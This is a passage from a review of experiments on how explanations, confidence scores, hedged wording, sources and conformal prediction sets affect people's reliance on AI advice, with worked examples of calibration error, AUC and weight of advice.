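In the pilot study, explanations made people follow wrong recommendations more often, and this was probably not because the explanations misrepresented the model. The 150 participants judged 50 beer reviews with the help of a logistic regression, a simple model that gives each word a weight, and the highlights came directly from those weights. The effect was smaller when the display highlighted words for both possible answers. If a review opens with praise and ends in disappointment, a reader who sees only the praise highlighted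 can easily stop before the end. However, people given both sets of highlights did worse overall than those given one.

The main study also included a display that combined the two kinds of information. It explained only the recommended answer when the AI was confident, and added an explanation of the alternative when the AI was unsure. This display moved people's agreement with the AI somewhat in the intended direction, but did not significantly improve their accuracy compared with the other explanations.

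The baseline group already had a confidence score, so these results show how little explanations added to it, but they do not separate the benefit of the score from the benefit of the recommendation itself.

### Explanations compared with feedback on outcomes

People can also learn how reliable an AI is by seeing how its predictions turn out. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared this feedback with explanations in two online experiments with 800 and 711 participants. Participants read about couples who had met at speed-dating events, then estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They later saw a machine-learning model's estimate and could revise their own.

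Some participants saw which variables mattered most to the model in general, some saw which mattered for the couple in question, and others saw no explanation. Half of them also learned the actual outcome after each revised estimate. Ahn and colleagues measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

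If someone's first estimate is 40% and the AI's is 80%, a final estimate of 60% gives a weight of 0.5. A final estimate of 90% goes past the advice and gives a weight of 1.25, while one of 30% moves away from it and gives −0.25.

Neither type of explanation reliably increased reliance. Outcome feedback did, but predictions improved only slightly. The small improvement is surprising because the AI outperforms people on the task Ahn and colleagues chose, so greater reliance should have helped. They found that predictions improved so little because feedback made some people overshoot the AI's estimate and others move away from it. After following the AI on one couple and learning that their own first estimate had been better, participants relied on the AI less for the next couples and often went against it.

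A single outcome is poor evidence for relying on an AI more or less. If an AI correctly gives each of ten couples a 70% chance of a second date, about three of them will still not have one. Feedback also concerns past cases, so it helps people less than a confidence score does in deciding which prediction to doubt. Ahn and colleagues deliberately measured reliance without regard to whether the AI was right, so their main results do not show whether people became more selective about which predictions they followed.

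### An explanation study and an uncertainty study from the same team

Marusich, Bakdash and several colleagues tested explanations and uncertainty in separate studies with similar methods. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations, and *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) tested uncertainty information. In both, some participants decided alone, some saw an AI prediction, and some saw the prediction with either an explanation or uncertainty information, depending on the study.

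| | Alufaisan and colleagues | Marusich and colleagues, first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 300, from Mechanical Turk | 445, from Prolific, another recruitment site |
| Tasks | Income; reoffending | Income; credit risk; students' results |
| AI | Neural network; support vector machine | Random forest |
| AI accuracy | 84%; 69% | 88%; 76%; 82% |
| Additional information | A rule that explains the prediction | A picture of the prediction's uncertainty |
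| Effect of the prediction on accuracy | Improvement for income only | Improvement |
| Further effect of the additional information | None significant | Small improvement (p = 0.049) |

The explanations in the 2020 study were if-then rules. A rule for a defendant might name her age and number of previous offences, meaning that the model would make the same prediction for anyone who matched on both. Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some sense of when to doubt it. The rules did not significantly change this, nor did they make people follow the AI more often overall. Of the 200 participants who had AI advice, 14 did better than the AI, and 10 of those 14 had seen no explanation.

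Showing uncertainty had a measurable benefit in the 2023 study. Participants' confidence in their own answers also matched their accuracy more closely, which suggests that they were better at judging when to be sure. But the results do not establish that they rejected more of the AI's mistakes. The AI was more accurate than nearly all of them, so following it more often would also have raised their accuracy. To do better than the AI, participants had to be selective about when to follow it. Seven of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty did better than the AI, compared with two of the 150 who saw only the prediction, but these numbers are too small to rule out chance.

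The evidence in the table is not strong enough to conclude that uncertainty information helps and explanations do not. The 2023 comparison combined about 150 people per group across three tasks and only just reached statistical significance. The 2020 comparison for income had 50 people per group, so it could easily have missed a small benefit from the rules. The two studies also used different models and participants, and neither tested both kinds of information on the same people.

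Marusich and colleagues produced the uncertainty figures by making 100 slightly altered copies of each case, running the model on them and taking the spread of its probabilities. They then checked the figures with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the correct answer, coded as 0 or 1. Low scores almost always went with correct predictions. But the score is calculated from the correct answer, and it generally falls below 0.25 when the model predicts that answer, because the model then gives it more than a 50% chance. The check therefore does not show how well the figures would help someone who did not yet know the answer tell right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers say they designed the method for experiments, not for real use, where the answers are unknown.

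### How the display presents uncertainty

Marusich and colleagues ran a second experiment with 600 people to compare ways of displaying the uncertainty. They showed either a single probability or a range of probabilities, and either a needle on a scale or a set of dots. The type of display made no significant difference to accuracy.

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) found that the format of confidence scores mattered in skin-cancer screening. Fifty lay people looked at photographs of 15 skin marks, three of them cancerous, and judged each one before and after seeing advice from a neural network. The network was right about 12 of the 15. Participants saw its confidence as a raw percentage, as a percentage corrected to match its actual accuracy, as a frequency corrected in the same way, or not at all.

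| Display of confidence | Followed the AI more when it was more confident? | Switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | No | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Corrected percentage | No | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Corrected frequency | Yes | 12 of 21 (57%) |

Only the frequency display made people adjust their reliance to the AI's confidence. This may be because counts are easier to understand than percentages, and Zhang and colleagues had also expressed confidence as a count out of ten. The display in the skin-cancer study also applied the confidence percentage twice, which made the gap between confident and doubtful outputs look larger and may be part of why it worked. For an output with 72% confidence, it stated that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar marks benign, and that 51 of those 72 would be benign. In the same way, 95% confidence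 becomes about 90 marks out of 100, and 60% becomes 36.

Overreliance did not fall with any display. The study had only about a dozen people per group and three wrong outputs, so it could not have detected a modest reduction. The outputs also suggest why a reduction was unlikely. The AI called one of the cancers benign with a raw confidence of 94%, but 86% of the participants had correctly identified it as cancer before seeing this advice. Any of them who followed the AI when it was confident would have given up a correct answer.

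The advice raised overall accuracy from 53% to 67%, still below the AI's 80%. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Participants wrongly judged a benign mark to be cancer 321 times before the advice and 215 times after it, while missed cancers went from 32 to 34. Missed cancers matter most for a screening tool, but overall accuracy does not count them separately.

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six ways of supplementing an AI's suggestions on a task about choosing meals for people with diabetes. Each of 108 participants answered 20 questions alone, then with an AI suggestion, and then with one of the six additions: two types of explanation, the AI's confidence, a request for the user's own confidence, questions to encourage reflection, and a record of how well the user and the AI had done so far.

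Their results show that people find it hard to be selective about AI advice, since wrong advice changed participants' minds about as often as right advice did. When a participant had given a wrong answer and the AI suggested the right one, the participant switched to the right answer in 200 of 481 cases (42%). When the participant had been right and the AI was wrong, the participant switched to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%).

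Accuracy rose significantly in the group that saw the AI's confidence (p = 0.004) and in one of the groups that saw an explanation (p = 0.018). The paper labels the textual and visual explanations inconsistently, so it is unclear which one helped. Asking users for their own confidence or asking them reflective questions had no significant effect. The study had 18 people per group and tested changes within each group over time, so its results cannot be used to rank the six kinds of help. They are evidence against the claim that explanations never help, but they do not show whether either gain came from users catching the AI's errors.

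Systems that answer in words can also express uncertainty through hedges such as "probably". *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging made people less confident and less willing to accept answers, but no more accurate. Hedging reduced reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike, whereas explanations had increased reliance on both in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues.

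### Experiments from 2026

Most of these experiments used small models that classified a case and displayed highlighted words or bars. Language models can instead write a fluent justification for almost any answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (whether it seems coherent to people) from its utility (whether it helps them achieve their goal). A plausible justification for a wrong answer could worsen overreliance.

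In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who saw only the AI's prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations written by a language model made participants follow the prediction more often, but much of the increase was in following wrong predictions. Reliance therefore appears to have become less selective, and overall accuracy hardly changed. This exploratory analysis was not planned in advance, but the pattern closely resembles what Bansal and colleagues found with highlighted words six years earlier.

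*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the effects of the prediction and the explanation by showing them one after the other. Seeing the AI's answer raised participants' accuracy substantially, to 49.8%. This was still far below the 76% accuracy that the researchers had told them the AI had achieved, so many participants were rejecting advice that would have helped them. Explanations then raised participants' average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 without making them more accurate. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants, too few to rule out a small gain in accuracy. Still, a doctor who becomes more confident in a diagnosis without becoming more accurate sees less reason to order another test.

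*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It examines confidence and explanations together in a question-answering task where people cooperate with an AI. Explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question made reliance more selective, increasing appropriate switching by 12%. Fok and Weld's argument would predict that this kind of explanation helps, since a person can check the cited evidence against the question.

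## Measurements of how well AI confidence tracks AI errors

A confidence score can help someone choose between right and wrong advice only if it tends to be higher when the advice is right. The income-prediction model that Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested met this condition, and participants who saw its score relied more on its better advice. Large language models, which many people now use for advice, will give a confidence percentage for almost any answer on request. Recent measurements suggest that the same percentage can be accurate on one task and nearly meaningless on another.

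### Calibration error and discrimination

Suppose a model gives 200 answers. It attaches 90% confidence to 100 of them, of which 75 are right, and 60% to the other 100, of which 55 are right. The gaps are 15 and 5 points. Their average, weighted by the number of answers in each group, is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = (100/200) × |90% − 75%| + (100/200) × |60% − 55%| = 10 points

An AI's answers come with many different confidence percentages, so researchers sort the answers into confidence bands, often ten, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each. The result depends partly on where they set the boundaries between bands. It also doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low, so many studies separately report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy.

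A low calibration error doesn't make a confidence score useful. The bank's model that printed 80% beside every recommendation, and was right 80% of the time, had a calibration error of zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the more extreme example of a model that gets every question wrong, attaches 0% confidence to every answer, and is also perfectly calibrated.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one. The 200 answers above contain 130 right and 70 wrong ones, which make 9,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 75 × 45 = 3,375 pairs and ties in 4,350, so

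AUC = (3,375 + 4,350/2) / 9,100 = 0.61

Poor calibration is the easier fault to fix. A developer who knows how the 200 answers turned out can replace the 90% labels with 75% and the 60% labels with 55%. The calibration error on those answers falls to zero, but the AUC stays at 0.61 because the new labels leave the answers in the same order. A model that showed 99% beside every right answer and 95% beside every wrong one would be badly calibrated, yet a user who noticed the pattern could catch every mistake.

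### What language models' percentages are worth

Researchers can get a confidence figure from a language model in two ways. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so when it answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, researchers can use the probability of that letter as its confidence. They can also ask the model how confident it is, and it generates a percentage as text. Companies often restrict access to token probabilities, so most recent studies use the stated percentage.

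*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reported calibration errors above 70% for most models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Some of the measured error came from the exam itself, because a wrong answer key makes a model look overconfident when it is right. After *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty items, the calibration error of Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 56 to 49 points on the whole exam, and from 74 to 45 on the revised items.

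Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The models' average confidence was 88%, and their average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, as people are.

To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, Michael and colleagues had the models guess how long a person would live, given the person's sex and current age. The models also gave the probability that their guess was within a set number of years of the truth, and the researchers compared this with the true probability from official life tables. On the hardest version, which allowed an error of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. Across all versions, the calibration error averaged 3.7 points for the five models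 marketed as reasoning models and 15.0 points for the other six.

Some newer models do well on a broader test. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and used the Brier score, which penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. Lower scores are better, and someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models.

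Fifty of the questions were impossible to answer without having been there, such as what colour a certain kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day. The better models usually gave these answers 25% confidence, as an honest guesser would. Earlier work had found models less cautious. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that even leading models struggled to decline questions that had no answer, and that training models to reason made this worse. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models often produced an answer even when their written reasoning contained signs that the question had none. The newer result doesn't prove that models have become more cautious, because ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked for a percentage with each answer. A model may give a low percentage when asked for one but still answer fluently when it isn't asked.

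### One model on different tasks

The calibration of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, varies widely between studies, but in two of them its confidence closely matched its accuracy. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that its average confidence was only 0.1 points above its accuracy when telling AI-generated portraits from photographs. In a chart-reading quiz in Sánchez's *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), its confidence averaged 97.9 out of 100 and it was right 97.1% of the time.

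The model was far too optimistic about its ability to do research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had the Ultra version list open conjectures in geometric analysis and estimate its chance of resolving each one. The researchers removed conjectures that were flawed or already solved, which left 87. The model's estimates for these averaged 61.7%, but it resolved nine (10.3%).

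The design probably widened the gap. The model chose the conjectures itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or more, which favours problems whose chances it had overestimated. It also gave its estimates before attempting the problems, whereas a doctor or loan officer would see an AI's confidence in a finished answer.

The estimates still ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUC of 0.71. The model resolved four of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%). These rates are imprecise because there were only nine successes. A mathematician could still reasonably use the ranking to decide what to try first, but not the 61.7% to decide whether the project was worth starting.

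The portrait study found nearly the opposite. The leading models released in July 2026 were close to calibrated on average, but their confidence was at most 12.4 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The largest gap among the models from June was 7.8 points. A user would often see similar confidence figures for right and wrong answers.

The same confidence percentage can also correspond to different accuracy in different models. In the chart quiz, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average confidence was 97.8, almost identical to GPT-5.6 Sol's, but its accuracy was only 84.3%. Sánchez also had six models answer questions by searching a folder of financial documents. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was 82.9% when the folder held only relevant documents and 78.9% when it also held irrelevant ones. Sánchez warns that models may attach the same confidence to right and wrong answers in this kind of task. Sánchez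 works for the company Toryx. An audit found that several of the paper's conclusions depended on how its automatic grader scored the answers.

A model's internal activity may predict its errors better than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy can be computed from this activity, but the model's stated percentage barely tracks that estimate. Adjusting the activity to make the two match reduced calibration error. In a study of small open models, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. Token probabilities were a better measure of confidence, though still a poor one. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, the calibration error was 50 points with token probabilities and 78 with stated percentages.

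These results make it harder to treat output uncertainty and opacity as separate problems. Developers may have to examine a model's internals to produce a good confidence score, but the person who reads the score doesn't need to understand what the developers found.

### Medical questions and predictions

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) tested three general-purpose models on the same 318 cases. Their average confidence in their first diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5, and it hardly varied from case to case. Its correlation with the dermatologists' own confidence was 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.08 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A case that is hard for a dermatologist need not be hard for an AI, so these correlations don't measure discrimination,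 which is how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its errors. But they suggest that if a hospital referred patients to a specialist only when one of these models reported low confidence, it would miss the patients about whom specialists were unsure.

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, put 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams to five models. They added warnings to some versions of the questions, such as a note that clinical details might be incomplete. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right on 82–84% of the questions with or without the warnings, and its confidence was slightly below its accuracy. The older GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were overconfident. The warnings removed no information from the questions, so there was little reason for confidence to fall, although the researchers criticise models for not becoming less confident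 after a warning.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues' other test is more relevant to a doctor with an incomplete patient record. They replaced the correct option with "insufficient information". Models differed widely in how often they chose that option, and some kept selecting a wrong answer with high confidence.

Models' confidence can be much less accurate when they make predictions. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found calibration errors of only 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on multiple-choice questions about scientific mechanisms. But every model was overconfident when judging whether future advances were feasible, with errors of 16 to 31 points. Lending and bail decisions also depend on predictions, but banks and courts usually have thousands of past cases on which to calibrate a specialised model,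 whereas no comparable record exists for future scientific advances.

### How people read confidence in words

Users may never see a model's internal confidence, even when it is informative. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' token probabilities with 301 people's confidence in the models' answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, both long superseded, answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each participant read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's confidence.

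| Model | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The ordinary explanations therefore conveyed little of what the probabilities contained. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and whether they began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People seem to have treated length as evidence, because longer explanations made them more confident that the answer was right but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC of their estimates was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a short statement of the answer and the model's confidence.

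The opening phrases strongly affected people's confidence. When the researchers kept only the trials in which the phrase happened to match the model's token probability, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. This simulation used existing data, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a system that always matched its wording to its confidence.

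However, the participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, but they would have been right 39% of the time if they had kept the model's answer. They could better tell when the AI was likely to be wrong but did not know enough to do better themselves.

The wording of a hedge also affects how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on none of the answers that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" and on 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 52% of answers introduced with "I'm pretty sure" and 84% of those introduced with "I'm pretty confident", though the two phrases mean nearly the same thing.

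In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how hedges in AI answers affect people's decisions, using a preregistered experiment with 404 people. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could consult any source they liked. One group had no AI, and the others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, either without hedges or with hedges on half of the answers. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", made people agree with the AI less often and give more correct answers. An exploratory analysis suggests that people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

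This benefit is real, but it did not come from people using the hedges to locate errors. The researchers hedged right and wrong answers alike, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right. The AI was also right on only half of the questions, no better than chance, so anyone who could do better with other sources gained by following it less. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, hedges placed this way could just as easily make people's answers less accurate.

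### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, examined what else in an answer might reveal a mistake. In their preregistered experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional language model that was wrong half the time. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered each question correctly. The researchers varied whether the model's answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

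| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Sources made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, although people clicked on a link in only about a quarter of cases. This fits Fok and Weld's view that people benefit from information they can use to check an answer.

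People shown sources still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers, even though the links generally led to accurate information. When an explanation accompanied the sources, people accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong answers.

Some explanations contradicted the answer. One answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contained such a contradiction. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one, and the researchers had not added the contradictions deliberately, so other features of those questions may explain part of the effect. Users would also lose this clue if a model wrote more consistent explanations for its wrong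 answers.

### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction replaces the single score with a set of answers that has a known chance of including the right one. For a model that diagnoses skin conditions, a developer who wants a 90% chance could proceed as follows:

1. Set aside 99 cases with known diagnoses that the model did not see in training.
2. For each case, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high result means that the truth surprised the model.
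3. Sort the 99 results from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. For each new patient, list every diagnosis for which 1 minus the model's probability is no more than 0.80. In other words, list every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%.

If a patient's probabilities are 85% for eczema, 10% for psoriasis and 5% for a fungal infection, the list contains only eczema. If they are 40%, 35% and 25%, the list contains all three conditions, so a longer list means the diagnosis is less certain.

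The method works because a new patient from the same population as the 99 earlier ones is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, so the chance that the new result is among the lowest 90 is at least 90%. The model's probabilities need not be calibrated, though a poor model produces longer lists.

The guarantee applies to the average across all patients, so coverage can be lower for some of them. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients have common conditions and 20 have rare ones. If the list includes the right diagnosis for 76 of the first group and 14 of the second, it meets the 90% guarantee overall but covers only 70% of the patients with rare conditions. Developers can set a separate threshold for each group if they can identify the groups in advance and have enough cases from each. The guarantee may no longer hold if the patients change after the developer has set the threshold.

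*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial in which people made more accurate decisions with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same chance of including the right answer. Varying the size of the set with the difficulty of the case therefore helped. The comparison does not show that a set is better than one answer with a good confidence score.

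*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined. A list of three diagnoses reminds a doctor of alternatives she might have missed, but unless it also gives their probabilities, she has to judge for herself which is most likely.

### Checking confidence before relying on it

A hospital or bank can reasonably show staff a confidence score if it has tested the same model on the same kind of case and found that the score separates right outputs from wrong ones. A percentage that a language model writes on request does not meet that standard by itself, even if the model has done well on published tests. Systems that withhold advice when confidence is low need the same testing, because they depend on the same score.

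Such a test needs many cases. If answers marked 90% are right 90% of the time, the number of correct answers in a sample of 100 will usually vary by chance between 84 and 96, so the hospital could not tell a true 90% from 85%. With 1,000 answers, the range narrows to about two points either side of 90%. The test also needs enough rare and difficult cases, because a good average can hide poor scores on them.

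A hospital can often confirm a diagnosis later, for instance with a biopsy. A bank can check the model's confidence in its advice to lend against whether borrowers repay. But it has almost no direct evidence about the advice to refuse, where mistakes harm applicants most, because it never sees whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

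## Experiments that vary what users see of the model

To find out how opacity itself affects reliance, researchers have to keep the AI's advice the same and change only how much of the model people can see. If Zhang and Hußmann are right, this change should have little effect on reliance unless it also helps people judge whether the output is correct. Most results fit this prediction, but explanations helped a good deal in a few experiments.

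### The same model with its workings shown or hidden

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) came close to a direct test with four preregistered experiments on 3,800 lay people. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some participants saw these multipliers, and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight shown on the screen. Both versions predicted the same rounded price for every apartment in the experiment, so any difference in behaviour came from the display.

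The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. They practised on 10 apartments, learning the true price after each one, and then estimated the prices of 12 more. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high. A linear model adds the same amount for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so participants who could see the amounts had a clue to the mistake.

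People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow it significantly more closely on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than they were. On the two unusual apartments, people who saw the workings corrected the model less than people who did not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results.

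Participants who saw the workings of the two-feature version of the model could predict its output better than the rest. Buijsman's objection that participants in several failed studies never understood the model therefore does not apply to this experiment.

The later experiments suggest that the model's numbers distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants gave their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than participants who saw them in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that the apartment had an unusual layout, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the workings almost disappeared. The note pointed out why the prediction was doubtful in this case without describing the model.

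Each participant saw only two unusual apartments, and the model made the same kind of error on both, so the result may not hold for other kinds of error. It is still good evidence that people can understand a model better without becoming better at catching its errors.

### When checking takes less effort than solving

The case for explanations rests largely on *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). In five experiments, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues assume that people weigh effort against reward, often without noticing, when they choose between accepting the advice, solving the maze themselves and using the explanation to check the advice.

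Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points to someone and the AI is right in 80% of mazes. Accepting its advice unchecked is then worth 8 points on average. If solving a maze takes effort S and always succeeds, solving is worth 10 − S. If reading the explanation takes effort C and always shows whether the advice is right, checking is worth

10 − C − 0.2 × S

because the advice turns out to be wrong one time in five, and she then has to solve the maze as well.

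| | Accept | Solve | Check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze (S = 1), explanation takes as much effort (C = 1) | 8 | 9 | 8.8 | Solve |
| Hard maze (S = 6), no explanation | 8 | 4 | | Accept |
| Hard maze, clear explanation (C = 0.5) | 8 | 4 | 8.3 | Check |
| Hard maze, confusing explanation (C = 2) | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | Accept |
| Hard maze, confusing explanation, right answer worth 20 | 16 | 14 | 16.8 | Check |

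The results were consistent with this reasoning. On easy mazes, explanations did not change overreliance, but on harder ones they reduced it, and they reduced it more when they were easier to read. Overreliance also fell when right answers paid more. In the last experiment, 76 participants put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to read and on those for harder mazes.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking an explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, people answering a reading question have to read a passage, and a written justification gives them more to read. When people guess the calories in a photographed meal, a list of ingredients helps little because they also have to guess the calories in each ingredient.

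### Long tasks and unclear cases

Zhang reports a study from 2024 in which difficulty had the opposite effect. Two hundred people read short biographies online and chose each person's profession with advice from an AI. Some also saw a feature-based explanation. The explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when the biographies were easy, but the benefit shrank as the biographies became harder. On the hardest ones, explanations tended to increase overreliance.

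Difficulty means different things in the two studies. A large maze takes longer than a small one but requires no extra knowledge, and anyone can still trace a highlighted path. In Zhang's study, a hard biography is one that readers disagree about, and more effort may not settle the question.

Suppose a biography mentions portraits and weddings, and the AI answers "painter" and highlights "portraits". Most readers would think of a photographer anyway, and they can see from the highlighting what misled the AI. Another biography mentions surgical training and a post at a medical school, so the person could be a surgeon or a professor. If the AI answers "surgeon" and highlights "surgical", the highlighting doesn't help the reader choose between the two.

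Both results make sense if people can use an explanation only when they can nearly judge the case themselves. In the maze, the highlighted path leaves people little to work out, so they can judge even a hard maze. In a biography, a highlighted word is only a hint, which is enough for a reader who almost knows the answer. Fok and Weld's argument about verification leads to much the same condition. That is discouraging for medicine or lending, where institutions often want AI for the decisions that people find hard.

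The evidence about hard cases has weaknesses. Zhang measured difficulty by how much participants agreed with one another, but the same biography may be hard for one reader and easy for another. The hard biographies may also have differed from the easy ones in other ways, such as having worse explanations.

A second study in Zhang's thesis measured difficulty for each person separately. It used the electrical brain activity (EEG) of 34 people during an image-recognition task to estimate their mental workload. This method could only sort decisions into easy and hard. Participants again relied on the AI less appropriately when the decision was hard. The explanations had no significant effect, although there were signs that they might help with easy decisions. With so few participants, the study only slightly supports the idea that explanations help with easy decisions but not hard ones.

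### An explanation that raised confidence and one that raised accuracy

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found a similar contrast between two tasks. The experiment described earlier, in which explanations raised confidence but not accuracy, used visual puzzles with a missing panel. Students' accuracy was 37.0% before any advice, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they saw the explanation. The explanation was either a heat map or a text written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

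When the AI was wrong, participants gave the right answer in 33.7% of cases both before and after the explanation, so the explanations produced no net gain in catching errors.

The same team then gave logic questions from the American law school admission test to 80 students, in four groups of 20. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 supplied the advice, and the researchers chose ten questions, six of which it had answered correctly.

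| Shown with the AI's answer | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Chose the right answer when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation written by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's own explanations helped people accept its right answers and correct its wrong ones, and people who saw them did better than the AI's 60%. This complementary performance is evidence against the claim that explanations only make people more compliant. The probabilities helped little, perhaps because the model often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers.

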